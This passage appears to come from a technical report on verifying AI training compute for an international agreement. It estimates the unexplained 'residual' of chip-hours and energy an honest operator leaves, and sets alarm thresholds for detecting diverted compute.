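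Casper and colleagues compare their itemized reports to the financial records that companies regularly send to regulators. Records can be kept confidential, but the comparison is weaker for a treaty between rival governments, because the other party may have its own AI developers, whereas a tax office doesn't compete with the companies it audits.

Operators could reveal less by recording only broad categories, such as "data preparation", "hardware test" or "training-method research". This would protect most of the detail, and an agreement could require fuller records only for the sensitive categories. But it would also make false labels easier to defend, because an operator can plausibly put more kinds of work in a broader category.

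Alternatively, the operator could keep detailed records but give the verifier only a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The verifier could pick some records at random, read them in a place that both sides trust, and use the hashes to check that the operator hadn't rewritten them after they were chosen. The other records would stay private.

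If the verifier opened 5% of the records, it would have a 64% chance of opening at least one of a hidden project's 20 false entries. But a hash shows only that an entry hasn't changed, so an entry that was false from the start would pass. To catch it, the verifier would also have to inspect the code and re-run part of the job, which would expose more of the research than the written record does.

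## Uncertainty in turning meter readings into compute

An operator can document every job, test and repair and still show a residual, because the records and the instruments use different units. Electricity meters measure energy, job records count chip-hours, and the compute a declared model requires is counted in operations. To compare any two of these, the verifier needs a conversion factor, such as the average power of a busy chip, and an error in that factor looks the same as missing compute.

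*Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, shows how this can happen. Training the video model Seaweed-7B reportedly took 665,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about 465 megawatt-hours at the H100's rated power of 700 watts. The study later converts this energy back into GPU-hours but assumes that chips in training draw only 80% of their rated power, which gives about 831,000 GPU-hours. A verifier that metered 465 megawatt-hours and made the same assumption would find 166,000 GPU-hours unexplained, or 20% of its estimate, even if the operator's records were complete.

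### Recomputation

Calculating how to change a model's parameters requires intermediate results from earlier in the same training step. Storing all of these takes a lot of memory, so training software often discards some and recomputes them when they are needed. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips executed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A verifier that estimated the executed operations correctly but made no allowance for recomputation would find a third of them unexplained.

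That example is probably on the high side. As a rule of thumb, the forward pass, which produces the intermediate results, takes a third of a training step's operations. Repeating the whole pass once would raise the executed operations to 1.33 times what the model requires, so a quarter of the executed operations would be unexplained.

An operator can document recomputation fairly easily, because its training code determines which results the chips compute twice. But published figures often leave it out. Reflection, for example, excludes it from Beam's MFU, so readers can't tell how many operations Beam's chips executed. An agreement could forbid recomputation, but Baker and colleagues expect this would make training substantially less efficient. Recomputation is mostly a problem in training, since chips running a finished model don't normally recompute anything.

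### MFU in different stages of training

A verifier that starts from chip-hours needs to know the MFU, but not how many operations the chips executed. MFU can vary widely within one project. When Reflection trained Beam, MFU fell from 21% in steady pretraining to 13.7% in later training with a context (the amount of text the model handles at once) of 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7% with a context of 512,000.

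The 512,000-token stage lasted about a day and had a goodput of 86.1%. If a verifier applied the pretraining MFU to this stage, the declared operations would explain 32% of the chip-hours. Interruptions would account for 14 percentage points of the unexplained share, and the wrong MFU for the other 54.

Part of the drop in MFU occurs because Reflection's count of operations leaves out the core of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares tokens with one another. These comparisons made up only about 2% of the operations in pretraining, but their share grows with the length of the text. To compare stages, a verifier would have to count the same operations in each.

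A typical MFU from other projects could be just as misleading. Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly reach about 50%. If a verifier assumed 50% for Beam, the declared model would account for only 42% of the chip-hours used in steady pretraining.

The verifier could instead re-run a few steps on its own chips and measure the speed, but chips of the same model don't always perform equally well. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) reports results from the same tests on pairs of servers with eight GPUs each. The two B300 servers agreed to within 1.1% on every image model, while the two B200 servers differed by as much as 14%. If the verifier had the faster B200 server and the operator had the slower one, about 12% of the operator's chip-hours would be unexplained.

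Software can make a bigger difference. A B300 server running a development version of vLLM took 2.1 times as long to produce the first token of an answer as another B300 server running a production release. The verifier would therefore need the operator's exact software as well as the same chips.

Temperature has a smaller effect. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day when it trained Llama 3. A verifier can remove a daily cycle by averaging over whole days, but throughput might still be slightly lower in a hot month than in a cold one.

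### Idle and loaded power

An energy meter also records the energy that idle chips use. Manufacturers rarely publish idle power, according to *Measured from the feed*, and independent measurements differ. That study uses 59 watts for an idle H100, whereas *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) gives an average of 72.5 watts. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) gives about 71 watts with no program loaded and 121 watts with one. Power draw was almost the same whether the program held a real language model or an equal amount of empty data.

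| Chip | Rated power | Idle, no program loaded | Idle, program loaded | Under load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 59–73 W | About 121 W | Up to about 695 W |
| B200 | 1,000 W | About 140 W | About 218 W | 580–970 W |
| B300 | 1,100 W | About 135 W | About 190 W | 396–1,045 W |

Kim and colleagues measured the idle figures for the B300, and Zand and colleagues measured the loaded figures for the B200 and B300. The source for the B200's 140 watts doesn't specify whether a program was loaded.

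Loaded power depends heavily on the workload. In those tests, B300s drew 95% of their rated power when running a large vision transformer, but only 36% when running ConvNeXt, an image model that gives the chip many small tasks. So a rack drawing half its rated power may have half its chips working hard or all of them doing lighter work.

The 756 GPUs that Lei and colleagues monitored used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at rated power. Excluding time when no program was loaded, execution-idle accounted for 13% of training jobs' time and 6% of their energy. A verifier that assumed all of the jobs' energy went into computing would overestimate the computing by about 6%.

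Even when a chip is busy, its power draw is a poor guide to how much it computes. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) reports measurements from almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. Increasing the batch size (the number of training examples processed together) from 1 to 128 raised the A100's average MFU from 0.4% to 28.1%, but raised its power only from 189 to 307 watts.

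The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts power from MFU. For the A100, the predictions were off by 11% on average, or about 34 watts at the higher power level. Each percentage point of MFU added about 4.5 watts, so a verifier working backwards from power to MFU could be wrong by 7 or 8 points, more than a quarter of the true value. When the researchers fitted a separate line for each number format and batch size, both of which an operator could declare, the average error fell to around 1% of power. However, each test used a single GPU, so the results don't include the power that GPUs use to exchange data in a large training run.

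### Meter accuracy

The power sensors built into GPUs can be quite inaccurate. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues showing that the sensors in A100s and H100s sample power during only about 25% of the running time. Correcting for this can change the measured energy by 35% on average, and by up to 65%. The gaps in sampling should matter less for long, steady workloads than for short bursts.

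Laboratory meters are far more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes one connected to a server with four H100s. The meter's stated accuracy is 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range, or about 2.3 watts on a reading of 1,000 watts at the settings the researchers used.

Comparable figures for rack and building meters in AI clusters are hard to find. A 1% error would equal 72,000 GPU-hours a month on a fully active cluster of 10,000 GPUs. If the meter always reads slightly high, measuring for longer doesn't remove the error.

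The meter's position may matter more than its accuracy. Baker and colleagues point out that a few standard electricity meters might be enough for a whole data center. But the verifier would then have to subtract the power used by cooling, network equipment and ordinary processors. Lei and colleagues cite an estimate that GPUs use only about 41% of the power in AI clusters. If the verifier's figure for the other 59% were off by 5%, its figure for the GPUs would be off by about 7%. Metering each GPU avoids this problem but could require thousands of extra devices and changes to the servers.

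### What an energy total can't exclude

Even with a perfect meter, the number of operations would be uncertain. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from an energy balance:

$$E = \bar{r}\,C + E_0$$

Here *E* is the measured energy, *C* is the number of operations, $\bar{r}$ is the average energy cost of an operation, and $E_0$ is overhead, such as idle power and cooling. The verifier measures only *E*, so it can calculate *C* only as precisely as it knows $\bar{r}$ and $E_0$.

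On an A100, the energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of differences in number format. With 16-bit numbers alone, it still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because it depends on the values being multiplied. One megajoule, roughly what an A100 uses in an hour under heavy load, could therefore power between 4.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> and 9.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> 16-bit operations. Overhead also varied, from 62.9 to 96.2 watts, depending on what the chip had loaded and how recently it had been working.

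These tests multiplied matrices of artificial data, which is simpler than real AI work. The researchers also tested part of a trained language model in two configurations, which used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation. Much of that arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, the format that used the least energy in the matrix tests. A verifier using a conversion factor from a matrix benchmark could therefore overestimate an honest operator's computing by a factor of two or more.

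Kimpson, Baker and Graham use these ranges to calculate a bound, which they call β:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{most undeclared operations the energy total can't exclude}}{\text{operations the chip could perform at its peak rate in that time}}$$

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| In addition, the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
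| In addition, that undeclared work would cost at least as much per operation as the language-model tests | 0.071 |
| In addition, that the chip had a program loaded throughout, which narrows the range of overhead | 0.059 |

In the worst case, the energy total can't rule out a whole chip's worth of undeclared computing. β can exceed 1 because the formula uses the peak rate for the declared number format, and some other formats run faster. The 1.16 figure assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its least favorable value at once, which may be impossible in practice. Experiments on an A100 showed that the true worst case is at least 0.41.

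The lower values depend on strong conditions. Re-running the declared work brings β down to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, which affects how much energy each operation uses. Otherwise β stays at about 1, and no method of checking the clock speed is ready for use. Reaching 0.34 also requires that the same work use almost the same energy on the verifier's hardware as on the operator's. If the difference were larger, as it might be between chips from different vendors, β would be about 0.54. The values in the last two rows of the table also depend on assumptions about the undeclared work and the state of the chip, and the verifier can't confirm these assumptions from the meter.

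Even 0.059 of a chip's peak rate is large compared with many operational losses. Real workloads don't reach the peak rate, and a chip that trains models at 40% of it would need about 15% of its time to perform that many operations.

All these values come from A100s and assume a perfect meter. The paper doesn't extend them to a whole cluster, where work can be spread unevenly across many chips. The values show how much undeclared computing would be consistent with the energy reading even if the verifier found no residual, so they aren't estimates of an honest operator's residual.

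### Errors in each unit

Chip-hours need the least conversion. If the verifier compares active chip-hours with job records, it only has to decide when a chip counts as active. In Lei and colleagues' data, execution-idle time made up 23.8% of running time when pauses of at least one second counted, but 15.6% when only pauses of at least ten seconds did. The two sides should therefore agree on the rule in advance. The remaining error should then be small.

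Chip-hours are a coarse measure because they don't show how hard a chip worked. Comparing them with a declared model instead of job records also brings back the uncertainty about MFU.

Matching power patterns against reference recordings avoids converting meter readings into operations, but it can also flag declared work by mistake. Even with a complete set of recordings, the detector Kimpson tested raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

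When compute is measured in energy or operations, conversion errors can be larger than any of the losses from failures, tests and repairs, and only undeclared research could leave a larger gap. Using an unsuitable value for model FLOPs utilization (MFU) can leave more than half of a run unexplained, while most large runs lose 3–15% to failures and restarts. The energy used by a 16-bit operation can also vary by a factor of two.

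Many of these errors stay roughly constant while the workload stays the same, so a verifier could measure them once and correct for them. It would have to repeat the measurement whenever the operator changed its model, software or stage of training. For example, when Beam moved from pretraining to its longest context, each counted operation took 2.7 times as many chip-hours.

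## A worked estimate of the honest residual

A cluster of 16,384 H100s supplies 35.4 million GPU-hours in 90 days. To estimate how many of them an honest operator would fail to explain, take each source of loss in turn and ask how much capacity it uses and how much of that use the records explain:

$$\text{expected residual} = \sum_i f_i\,(1 - e_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of capacity that source *i* uses and $e_i$ is the share of that use which the records explain. If maintenance takes 0.6% of capacity and the records explain 95% of it, maintenance adds 0.03% of capacity to the residual. Training steps kept in the declared model add nothing, because the declaration explains them.

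The estimate uses chip-hours, which avoids the errors of converting energy into operations. At level A, where the verifier sees only finished runs, the estimate assumes the verifier knows each run's true MFU.

Proposals differ on which chip-hours to start from. Scher and Thiergart compare declared use with the chips' total capacity, so idle hours count. Baker and colleagues count only the hours when chips were active. The choice greatly affects the result, so this estimate uses both baselines.

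### The inputs

The same hour can easily be counted twice. An hour on a spare node, for example, could be counted as spare capacity and again as idle time, a low-priority job or a wait for repair. To avoid this, the estimate first sets aside the hours that no job holds, then splits the remaining time between the declared training run and all other jobs, and finally takes recovery time and repeated steps out of the declared run. If an exploratory job crashes and repeats an hour of work, that hour counts only as exploratory.

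| Source | Share of what | Low | Central | High | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | Declared run | 1.5% | 5.4% | 7.5% | Derived; the split from repeated steps is assumed at both ends |
| Repeated steps | Declared run | 1.5% | 2.1% | 7.5% | As above |
| Bring-up burn-in | Capacity | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | Assumed |
| Retesting | Capacity | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.5% | Derived |
| Nodes out of service | Capacity | 0.3% | 2% | 4% | Central measured, others derived |
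| Idle spares | Capacity | 0 | 5% | 11% | Number of spares measured, idleness assumed |
| Maintenance | Capacity | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.2% | Assumed (2, 12 and 48 hours) |
| Unassigned idle time | Capacity | 3.4% | 8.3% | 17% | Ends measured, central derived |
| Cancelled and exploratory jobs | Job time | 18% | 40% | 90% | Ends derived, central assumed |

The central values for recovery and repeated steps come from the loss formula, using Llama 3's failure rate and a ten-minute recovery. They leave out pauses for saving checkpoints, which an operator can almost eliminate. Reflection did this for Beam by having a separate service write checkpoints while training continues. The low values come from splitting the 3% loss of Meta's 32,000-GPU job equally between recovery and repeated steps, and the high values come from splitting Beam's 15% loss the same way. Neither operator reports the actual split.

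The cluster is already in service, so burn-in is zero unless the operator installs new machines. The high value is based on the operator replacing a tenth of the nodes and testing the replacements for 72 hours. The central value for retesting includes one two-hour check of every server.

The central value for nodes out of service, 2%, is the level *SIGMA* reported after engineers had automated most of the repair process. The low value, about 0.3%, assumes Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, with one in seven taking a server out for a week and the rest a few hours. The one-in-seven share comes from the *SAKURAONE* cluster, where three of 21 faults needed a vendor part that took days to weeks to arrive. The high value combines the highest failure rate on Meta's RSC-1 cluster with the 56 hours *SIGMA*'s engineers needed for each fault before automation.

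Unassigned idle time is harder to estimate. Kokolis and colleagues report average utilization of 83% and 85% on Meta's two research clusters, which leaves about 16% of capacity not assigned to any job. Subtracting the central values for tests, repairs, spares and maintenance leaves a central value of 8.3% for idle time. The high value is 17%, which assumes that all the unused capacity on RSC-1 was idle. The low value is 3.4%, the share left over on the Solar Open cluster.

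Chips can be idle even when users are waiting for them. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's production clusters, which had plenty of idle GPUs in total, but these were scattered across machines, lacked available CPUs, were in the wrong part of the network, or were reserved for a user.

The last row matters most. Its low value comes from Beam's racks, where two of every 18 nodes ran lower-priority jobs and the rest of the cluster spent 1.7 of 21.9 days on other uses, for a total of 18%. The central value assumes that the quarter contains one declared run of 54 days, the period the Llama 3 figures cover, which leaves 36 days, or 40%, for other jobs. The high value is the estimated share of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute spending that didn't go to final training runs.

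### The residual at each record level

In the central case, jobs hold 84% of capacity, with 50.4% held by the declared run and 33.6% by other jobs. Some of the declared run's work is lost to failures, so the steps kept in the final model account for 46.6% of capacity. The other 53.4% is unexplained at level A.

| Source | Share of capacity, all unexplained at level A | Explained at level B | Left at level B | Explained at level C | Left at level C |
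|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled and exploratory jobs | 33.6% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Recovery time | 2.7% | 80% | 0.5% | 99% | 0.03% |
| Repeated steps | 1.1% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Retesting | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 95% | 0.01% |
| Nodes out of service | 2.0% | 0 | 2.0% | 95% | 0.10% |
| Idle spares | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% | 95% | 0.25% |
| Maintenance | 0.6% | 0 | 0.6% | 95% | 0.03% |
| Unassigned idle time | 8.3% | 0 | 8.3% | 95% | 0.41% |
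| **Total** | **53.4%** | | **16.5%** | | **0.8%** |

At level B, the verifier sees every job record and accepts each one as an explanation of the hours that the job held. Only 80% of recovery time counts as explained, because a job may give up its chips during rescheduling, which took roughly a fifth of the restart time that Lao and colleagues measured.

The 95% at level C is a guess. Beam's records were unclear for one failure in 99, which suggests 99%, while Lablup couldn't explain four in 21, which suggests about 80%. Both figures count failures rather than hours, but they are the closest published substitutes, so the low and high cases use them.

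The central residual falls from 18.9 million GPU-hours at level A to 5.9 million at level B and about 290,000 at level C. So better records cut the residual from tens of percent to under one percent, but job records alone aren't enough if the verifier counts idle chips.

A verifier would do better to rebuild usage totals from individual job and node records than to rely on the scheduler's summary reports. According to SchedMD's *sreport* manual, Slurm counts a node as allocated whenever someone has an ordinary reservation on it, even if no job is running. Its account reports then divide the idle reserved time evenly among the accounts with access. A verifier reading only these reports would mistake idle chips for used ones. If an operator takes one GPU out of service while a job is still using it, Slurm counts the same hours as both "allocated" and "down". If the total then exceeds the cluster's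 capacity, Slurm lowers the "down" figure to fit.

### Counting only busy chips

If the verifier counts only busy chips, most of the level B residual disappears, because broken nodes, idle spares and unassigned chips are not counted. The rest comes from repeated steps, tests and the busy part of exploratory jobs. Lei and colleagues found that GPUs were active for 61% of the time that longer jobs held them. If the same is true of the exploratory jobs here, busy chips account for 68% of the cluster's capacity. The table gives each residual as a share of the hours the verifier counts.

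| Case | All hours, A | All hours, B | All hours, C | Busy hours, A | Busy hours, B | Busy hours, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24% | 4% | 0.04% | 13% | 0.02% | Under 0.01% |
| Central | 53% | 17% | 0.8% | 32% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| High | 95% | 35% | 7% | 87% | 1.9% | 0.4% |

The low and high rows each set every input to one end of its range, so a real cluster should fall well between them.

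The very small figures for busy hours at level B hold only if the verifier matches each busy hour to a job that held that chip at that time. If it instead subtracts total job hours from total busy hours, it gets 68% minus 84%, a residual of about −16%. An operator could then run 5.6 million GPU-hours of undeclared work before the residual rose above zero.

The definition of "busy" can also greatly change the count. NVIDIA treats a job on its research clusters as idle only after an hour without GPU activity. Lei and colleagues used a threshold of five seconds, and 99% of the idle periods they found lasted less than 14 minutes. Under NVIDIA's rule, almost all of those periods would count as busy. Idle time also varied with the type of work. Once a program was loaded, GPUs serving models to users were idle 61% of the time, compared with about 13% for training jobs.

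### Published figures for whole clusters

No operator appears to publish a residual for a whole cluster, but some figures come close.

Kokolis and colleagues recorded over 150 million GPU-hours of jobs in 11 months on about 24,000 GPUs. If all of those GPUs were installed throughout, they could have supplied about 193 million GPU-hours, so the job records cover at least 78% of capacity. The reported utilization implies about 84%. That leaves 16–22% of capacity outside the job records, close to the central estimate of 17% at level B. The estimate takes its idle time from the same two clusters, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a match with independent data would be.

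Google's figures suggest a lower estimate. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) defines scheduling goodput as the time when a job has all the chips it needs, divided by the capacity of the fleet. Scheduling goodput was above 95% for jobs of every size on Google's TPUs, which would leave less than 5% unassigned. However, goodput for a single job size can't use the whole fleet as its denominator, so these figures may leave out chips that the scheduler had not assigned to any job. Google also deliberately keeps some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly.

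NVIDIA's reporting also supports the low end. The company says that hardware failures and healthy but unoccupied GPUs are infrequent problems on its research clusters, and that jobs holding GPUs without using them are more common. This idle time inside jobs fell from about 5.5% to 1% after NVIDIA began terminating idle jobs and showing users how much they wasted. A baseline measured before such a cleanup would be several times too high afterward.

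Idle GPUs use little power, so a small share of energy can correspond to a large share of chip-hours. Lei and colleagues attribute only 7% of GPU energy to unallocated or deep-idle periods. That is much lower than 17%, but it averages about 7 kilowatts. If an idle GPU draws 35 watts, as in the one job they show, 7 kilowatts represents about 200 of the cluster's 756 GPUs, or 26%. This conversion is rough because the cluster has six types of GPU.

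On some clusters the chips do far less work than the central case assumes. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports an average GPU compute utilization of 29% over ten days, even though jobs requesting more than one GPU waited a median of two days to start. A long queue therefore doesn't prove that a cluster is busy. The 29% isn't directly comparable with the 68%, because it measures how hard the chips worked as well as whether they worked.

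### How much the residual varies

Suppose first that failures are independent and arrive at a constant average rate, which makes them a Poisson process. If the average number in a period is *n*, the standard deviation is √*n*, so the relative variation is 1/√*n*. Llama 3's training averaged 7.8 unexpected interruptions per day. At that rate, the count varies by 36% from day to day but by only 4% from quarter to quarter.

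Some failures also cost more than others. If *L* is the time one failure costs, λ is the rate of failures and *T* is the length of the period, the standard deviation of the share of time lost is:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{E}[L^2]}{T}}$$

Each failure loses an average of 14 minutes in the central case (ten for recovery and four for repeated steps). We assume that the lost time per failure follows an exponential distribution, so that most losses are short and a few are several times the average, and that the declared run uses the whole cluster. Failures then take up 7.5% of a month on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

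A few events stop every job at once. Suppose that an average quarter has one of each of the following:

- A power outage that stops the cluster for 12 hours, followed by a 2.5-hour test of every node.
- A storage failure that stalls all jobs for six hours.
- A day when the operator uses the cluster for something else.

The lengths are assumptions, but one of each per quarter is modest. Beam's pretraining run alone lost 1.7 of its 21.9 days to other uses, and Reflection reports several power failures and several episodes of degraded storage over Beam's training as a whole.

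| Period | Expected failures | Relative variation in the number of failures | Standard deviation from failures | Standard deviation from shared events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.8 | 36% | 3.8 points | 12.6 points |
| 30 days | 233 | 6.6% | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 90 days | 698 | 3.8% | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

The shared events take up 44.5 hours per quarter on average, compared with about 162 hours for ordinary failures. Yet they account for over 90% of the variance, because the formula squares the length of each event. A standard deviation isn't very informative for a single day, since most days have no shared event and a few are almost entirely lost.

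Longer accounting periods reduce both kinds of variation at the same rate. Over a month, one 14.5-hour outage adds 2.0 percentage points and a day of other use adds 3.3. Over a quarter, they add 0.7 and 1.1 points.

Real failures vary more than the Poisson model predicts. Given the size of RSC-1 and its average failure rate, the rate over 30 days should vary by about 5–7%, but the highest 30-day average was about seven times the lowest and more than 20 standard deviations above the overall average. The failures weren't independent, because one driver bug or a few bad network links can stop many jobs within a few weeks.

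These variations apply in full only at level A. Job records explain the storage stall and the day of other use, so at level B only the outage remains. Changes in the number of idle chips probably matter more there. *SIGMA* describes a platform where unavailable capacity fell from 14% to 2% in four months, a bigger change than any of the events above would cause in a monthly account. At level C, the variation depends mostly on how well the operator documents unusual events. If undocumented, the outage would nearly double the central residual for the quarter, from 0.8% to 1.5%.

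If the verifier counts only busy chips, the tests that follow the outage add to the residual, but the outage itself does not. Testing every node for 2.5 hours adds about 41,000 GPU-hours, which would roughly double the busy-hour residual at level B.

### A larger cluster and a new one

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs supplies 216 million GPU-hours in 90 days. Its declared run would lose more time to failures. Salpekar and colleagues calculate a loss of 20% with Meta's redesigned recovery system and 56% without it. With the other inputs unchanged, the level A residual is 60% with the new system and 78% without it. The level B residual is 18% with it and 22% without it, and the level C residual is about 1% either way. Most of the extra loss is waiting time, which job records account for and a count of busy chips excludes.

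Ordinary failures average out better at this size. With 80 failures a day, the quarterly total varies by only about 1%. Shared events may average out too, since a cluster this large spans several buildings. If it has five buildings that lose power independently, outages are five times as frequent but each affects a fifth of the chips. The variance from outages is then a fifth of what it would be if all the chips were in one building. A storage failure or a bad software update could still affect all five.

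For the original cluster in its first quarter, we assume a 60-hour burn-in (2.8% of capacity) and 8% of nodes out of service, halfway between *SIGMA*'s figures from before and after automation. Failures are also more common early in a cluster's life. The SAKURAONE cluster had 13 faults in its first month of full operation, five in the second and three in the third. If three a month is normal, the quarter had 2.3 times the usual number. Applying this ratio to the declared run raises its loss from 7.5% to 17.5%.

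The residual is then 63% at level A, 26% at level B and 1.3% at level C. The change is greater when the verifier counts only busy chips. At level B, the residual then rises from 0.2% to 4.8%, almost entirely because of burn-in. A rule based on busy chips and job records could therefore work well at an established cluster but fail at a new one.

Slurm's totals cover only the time when a node belonged to the cluster, so tests run on a new node before it joins don't appear in the reports, even as idle time. The verifier would need to start from its own count of installed chips, with delivery dates.

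### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. All hours count, whether or not the chips were busy.

| Input | Range | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of job time on cancelled and exploratory jobs | 18–90% | 36–92% | 16–17% | 0.8% |
| Unassigned idle time | 3.4–17% | 51–58% | 12–25% | 0.6–1.3% |
| Idle spares | 0–11% | 51–57% | 12–23% | 0.6–1.1% |
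| Declared run's loss to failures | 3–15% | 51–57% | 16–17% | 0.8% |
| Share of time outside jobs that node records explain | 99–80% | 53% | 17% | 0.2–3.3% |
| Exploratory job time without an accepted purpose | 0–10% | 53% | 17–20% | 0.8–4.2% |

At level A, exploratory work affects the result far more than anything else. The failure rates that operators measure most carefully change it by only a few points. At level B, the number of idle chips determines the result, unless the verifier counts only busy chips.

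The 0.8% residual at level C depends heavily on the verifier accepting every job record. In the last row, the verifier also asks for a purpose, and the operator can't give a convincing one for 10% of exploratory job time. This adds 3.4 percentage points to the residual, about four times the original figure. Counting only busy chips would help little, because most of those jobs were actually using their chips.

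Better failure statistics would therefore improve the estimate very little. The missing data are more mundane:

- How a large developer divides one cluster's chips between declared runs and other jobs in a given quarter. Denain and Wu's estimates cover whole companies and a full year.
- How much idle, broken and reserved capacity changes from month to month.
- How often whole clusters stop, and for how long.
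- What share of chip-hours has no usable record after someone has searched all the logs.

Operators that use Slurm could publish much of the information on idle and broken capacity from data they already have, if they separate idle reservations from running jobs. Measuring the share without a usable record would take more work, because someone would have to pick hours at random, look for the matching job, test or repair entry, and count how often they found nothing.

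## Setting an alarm level and following it up

An honest operator will always leave some compute unexplained, so a verifier can't treat every residual as a violation. It needs a level at which to start asking questions, and both sides need to agree in advance on how to settle them.

### The alarm test

The simplest rule compares the residual with its honest average. If honest residuals have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the verifier raises an alarm when

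$$\text{residual} > \mu + z\sigma$$

A larger *z* means fewer false alarms. If honest residuals follow a normal distribution, *z* = 1.645 produces a false alarm in 5% of accounting periods. Now suppose the operator diverts an amount *D* to hidden work, which raises the expected residual to μ + *D*. For the residual to pass the alarm level 95% of the time, this new average has to lie another 1.645σ above that level:

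$$D = (1.645 + 1.645)\,\sigma = 3.29\,\sigma$$

For a cluster of 16,384 H100s over 90 days, a σ of 1% of capacity is about 354,000 GPU-hours. This is a little less than the variation that failures and shared outages alone would cause at level A. With this σ, the smallest diversion that the verifier would detect 95% of the time is 1.2 million GPU-hours. At 40% of the H100's peak rate, that is 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about half of what Beam's pretraining required. Smaller diversions are still risky for the operator, since one of 1% of capacity would set off the alarm about a quarter of the time.

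At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 200 clusters with quarterly accounts would produce 40 false alarms a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would leave fewer than one a year, but it would also raise *z* to 3.09 and the smallest reliably detectable diversion to 1.7 million GPU-hours.

Honest residuals probably don't follow a normal distribution, because a few long outages cause much of the variation. Suppose that outages of equal length caused all of it, arriving at random with an average of one per quarter. The standard deviation would also be one outage. If the verifier assumed a normal distribution and set the alarm level for 5% false alarms, it would take three outages to exceed that level, and three or more would occur in 8% of quarters. It would take five to exceed a level set for 0.1%, and five or more would occur in 0.37% of quarters, nearly four times as often as intended. The verifier can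 reduce this problem by subtracting outages it has confirmed before applying the test.

The verifier also has to estimate μ and σ from past accounts. With only four quarters of accounts, all free of diversion, it would have to set the alarm 2.6 observed standard deviations above the observed average, instead of 1.645, to keep false alarms at 5%. If the operator was already diverting compute in those quarters, the baseline will include the diversion.

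The test flags only high residuals. This makes sense for energy readings because hidden work can only add to the total, as Kimpson and colleagues point out. But when the comparison is with job records, an operator can lower the residual by padding them, so a verifier using job records should also ask about unusually low residuals.

Kimpson and colleagues' verifier instead raises an alarm only when the energy total exceeds the most that the declared work could honestly have used. This would cause no false alarms if the verifier had the right range of honest values, but it lets a dishonest operator hide undeclared work as long as the total stays below that maximum. The operator can hide the most when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's peak capacity. With less declared work there is less energy use to hide behind, and with more there is less free time on the chip. The resulting limits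 are the β values given earlier. They describe worst cases, so a verifier can't use them as σ in the formula above.

### What a fixed percentage allows

If σ stays at 1% of capacity, the amount of compute that can go undetected grows with the cluster and the accounting period.

| Cluster and period | Capacity (GPU-hours) | Smallest diversion detected 95% of the time (GPU-hours) | Operations at 40% of peak |
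|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 H100s, 90 days | 2.2 million | 73,000 | 1.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 16,384 H100s, 90 days | 35.4 million | 1.2 million | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 100,000 H100s, 90 days | 216 million | 7.1 million | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 100,000 H100s, one year | 876 million | 28.8 million | 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. In all but the smallest cluster, an operator could exceed the 10<sup>24</sup> limit with a fair chance of staying below the alarm level. The amount in the last row would be enough to pretrain Beam about 12 times.

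A longer period should reduce σ as a percentage, because random variation averages out. If the quarters varied independently, σ would fall to 0.5% over a year. The last row would then be about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, still twice the amount for a single quarter.

The parties to an agreement should therefore set its limit in operations or chip-hours, and then work out how small σ has to be. The treaty draft makes a related argument about locating existing chips: the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. Baker and colleagues also warn that a small fraction of all AI compute could fall within a verification method's margin of error.

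| Hidden compute to be detected 95% of the time | σ needed for 16,384 H100s over 90 days | σ needed for 100,000 H100s over a year |
|---|---|---|
| A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 16 H100s working throughout | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| A run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations | 0.006% | 0.0002% |
| An experiment of 10<sup>21</sup> operations | 0.0006% | 0.00002% |

The first value in the table may be achievable with good records of tests and repairs. The others are far smaller than the residual expected with such records (central estimate 0.8%), so σ could be that low only if the residual were extremely steady.

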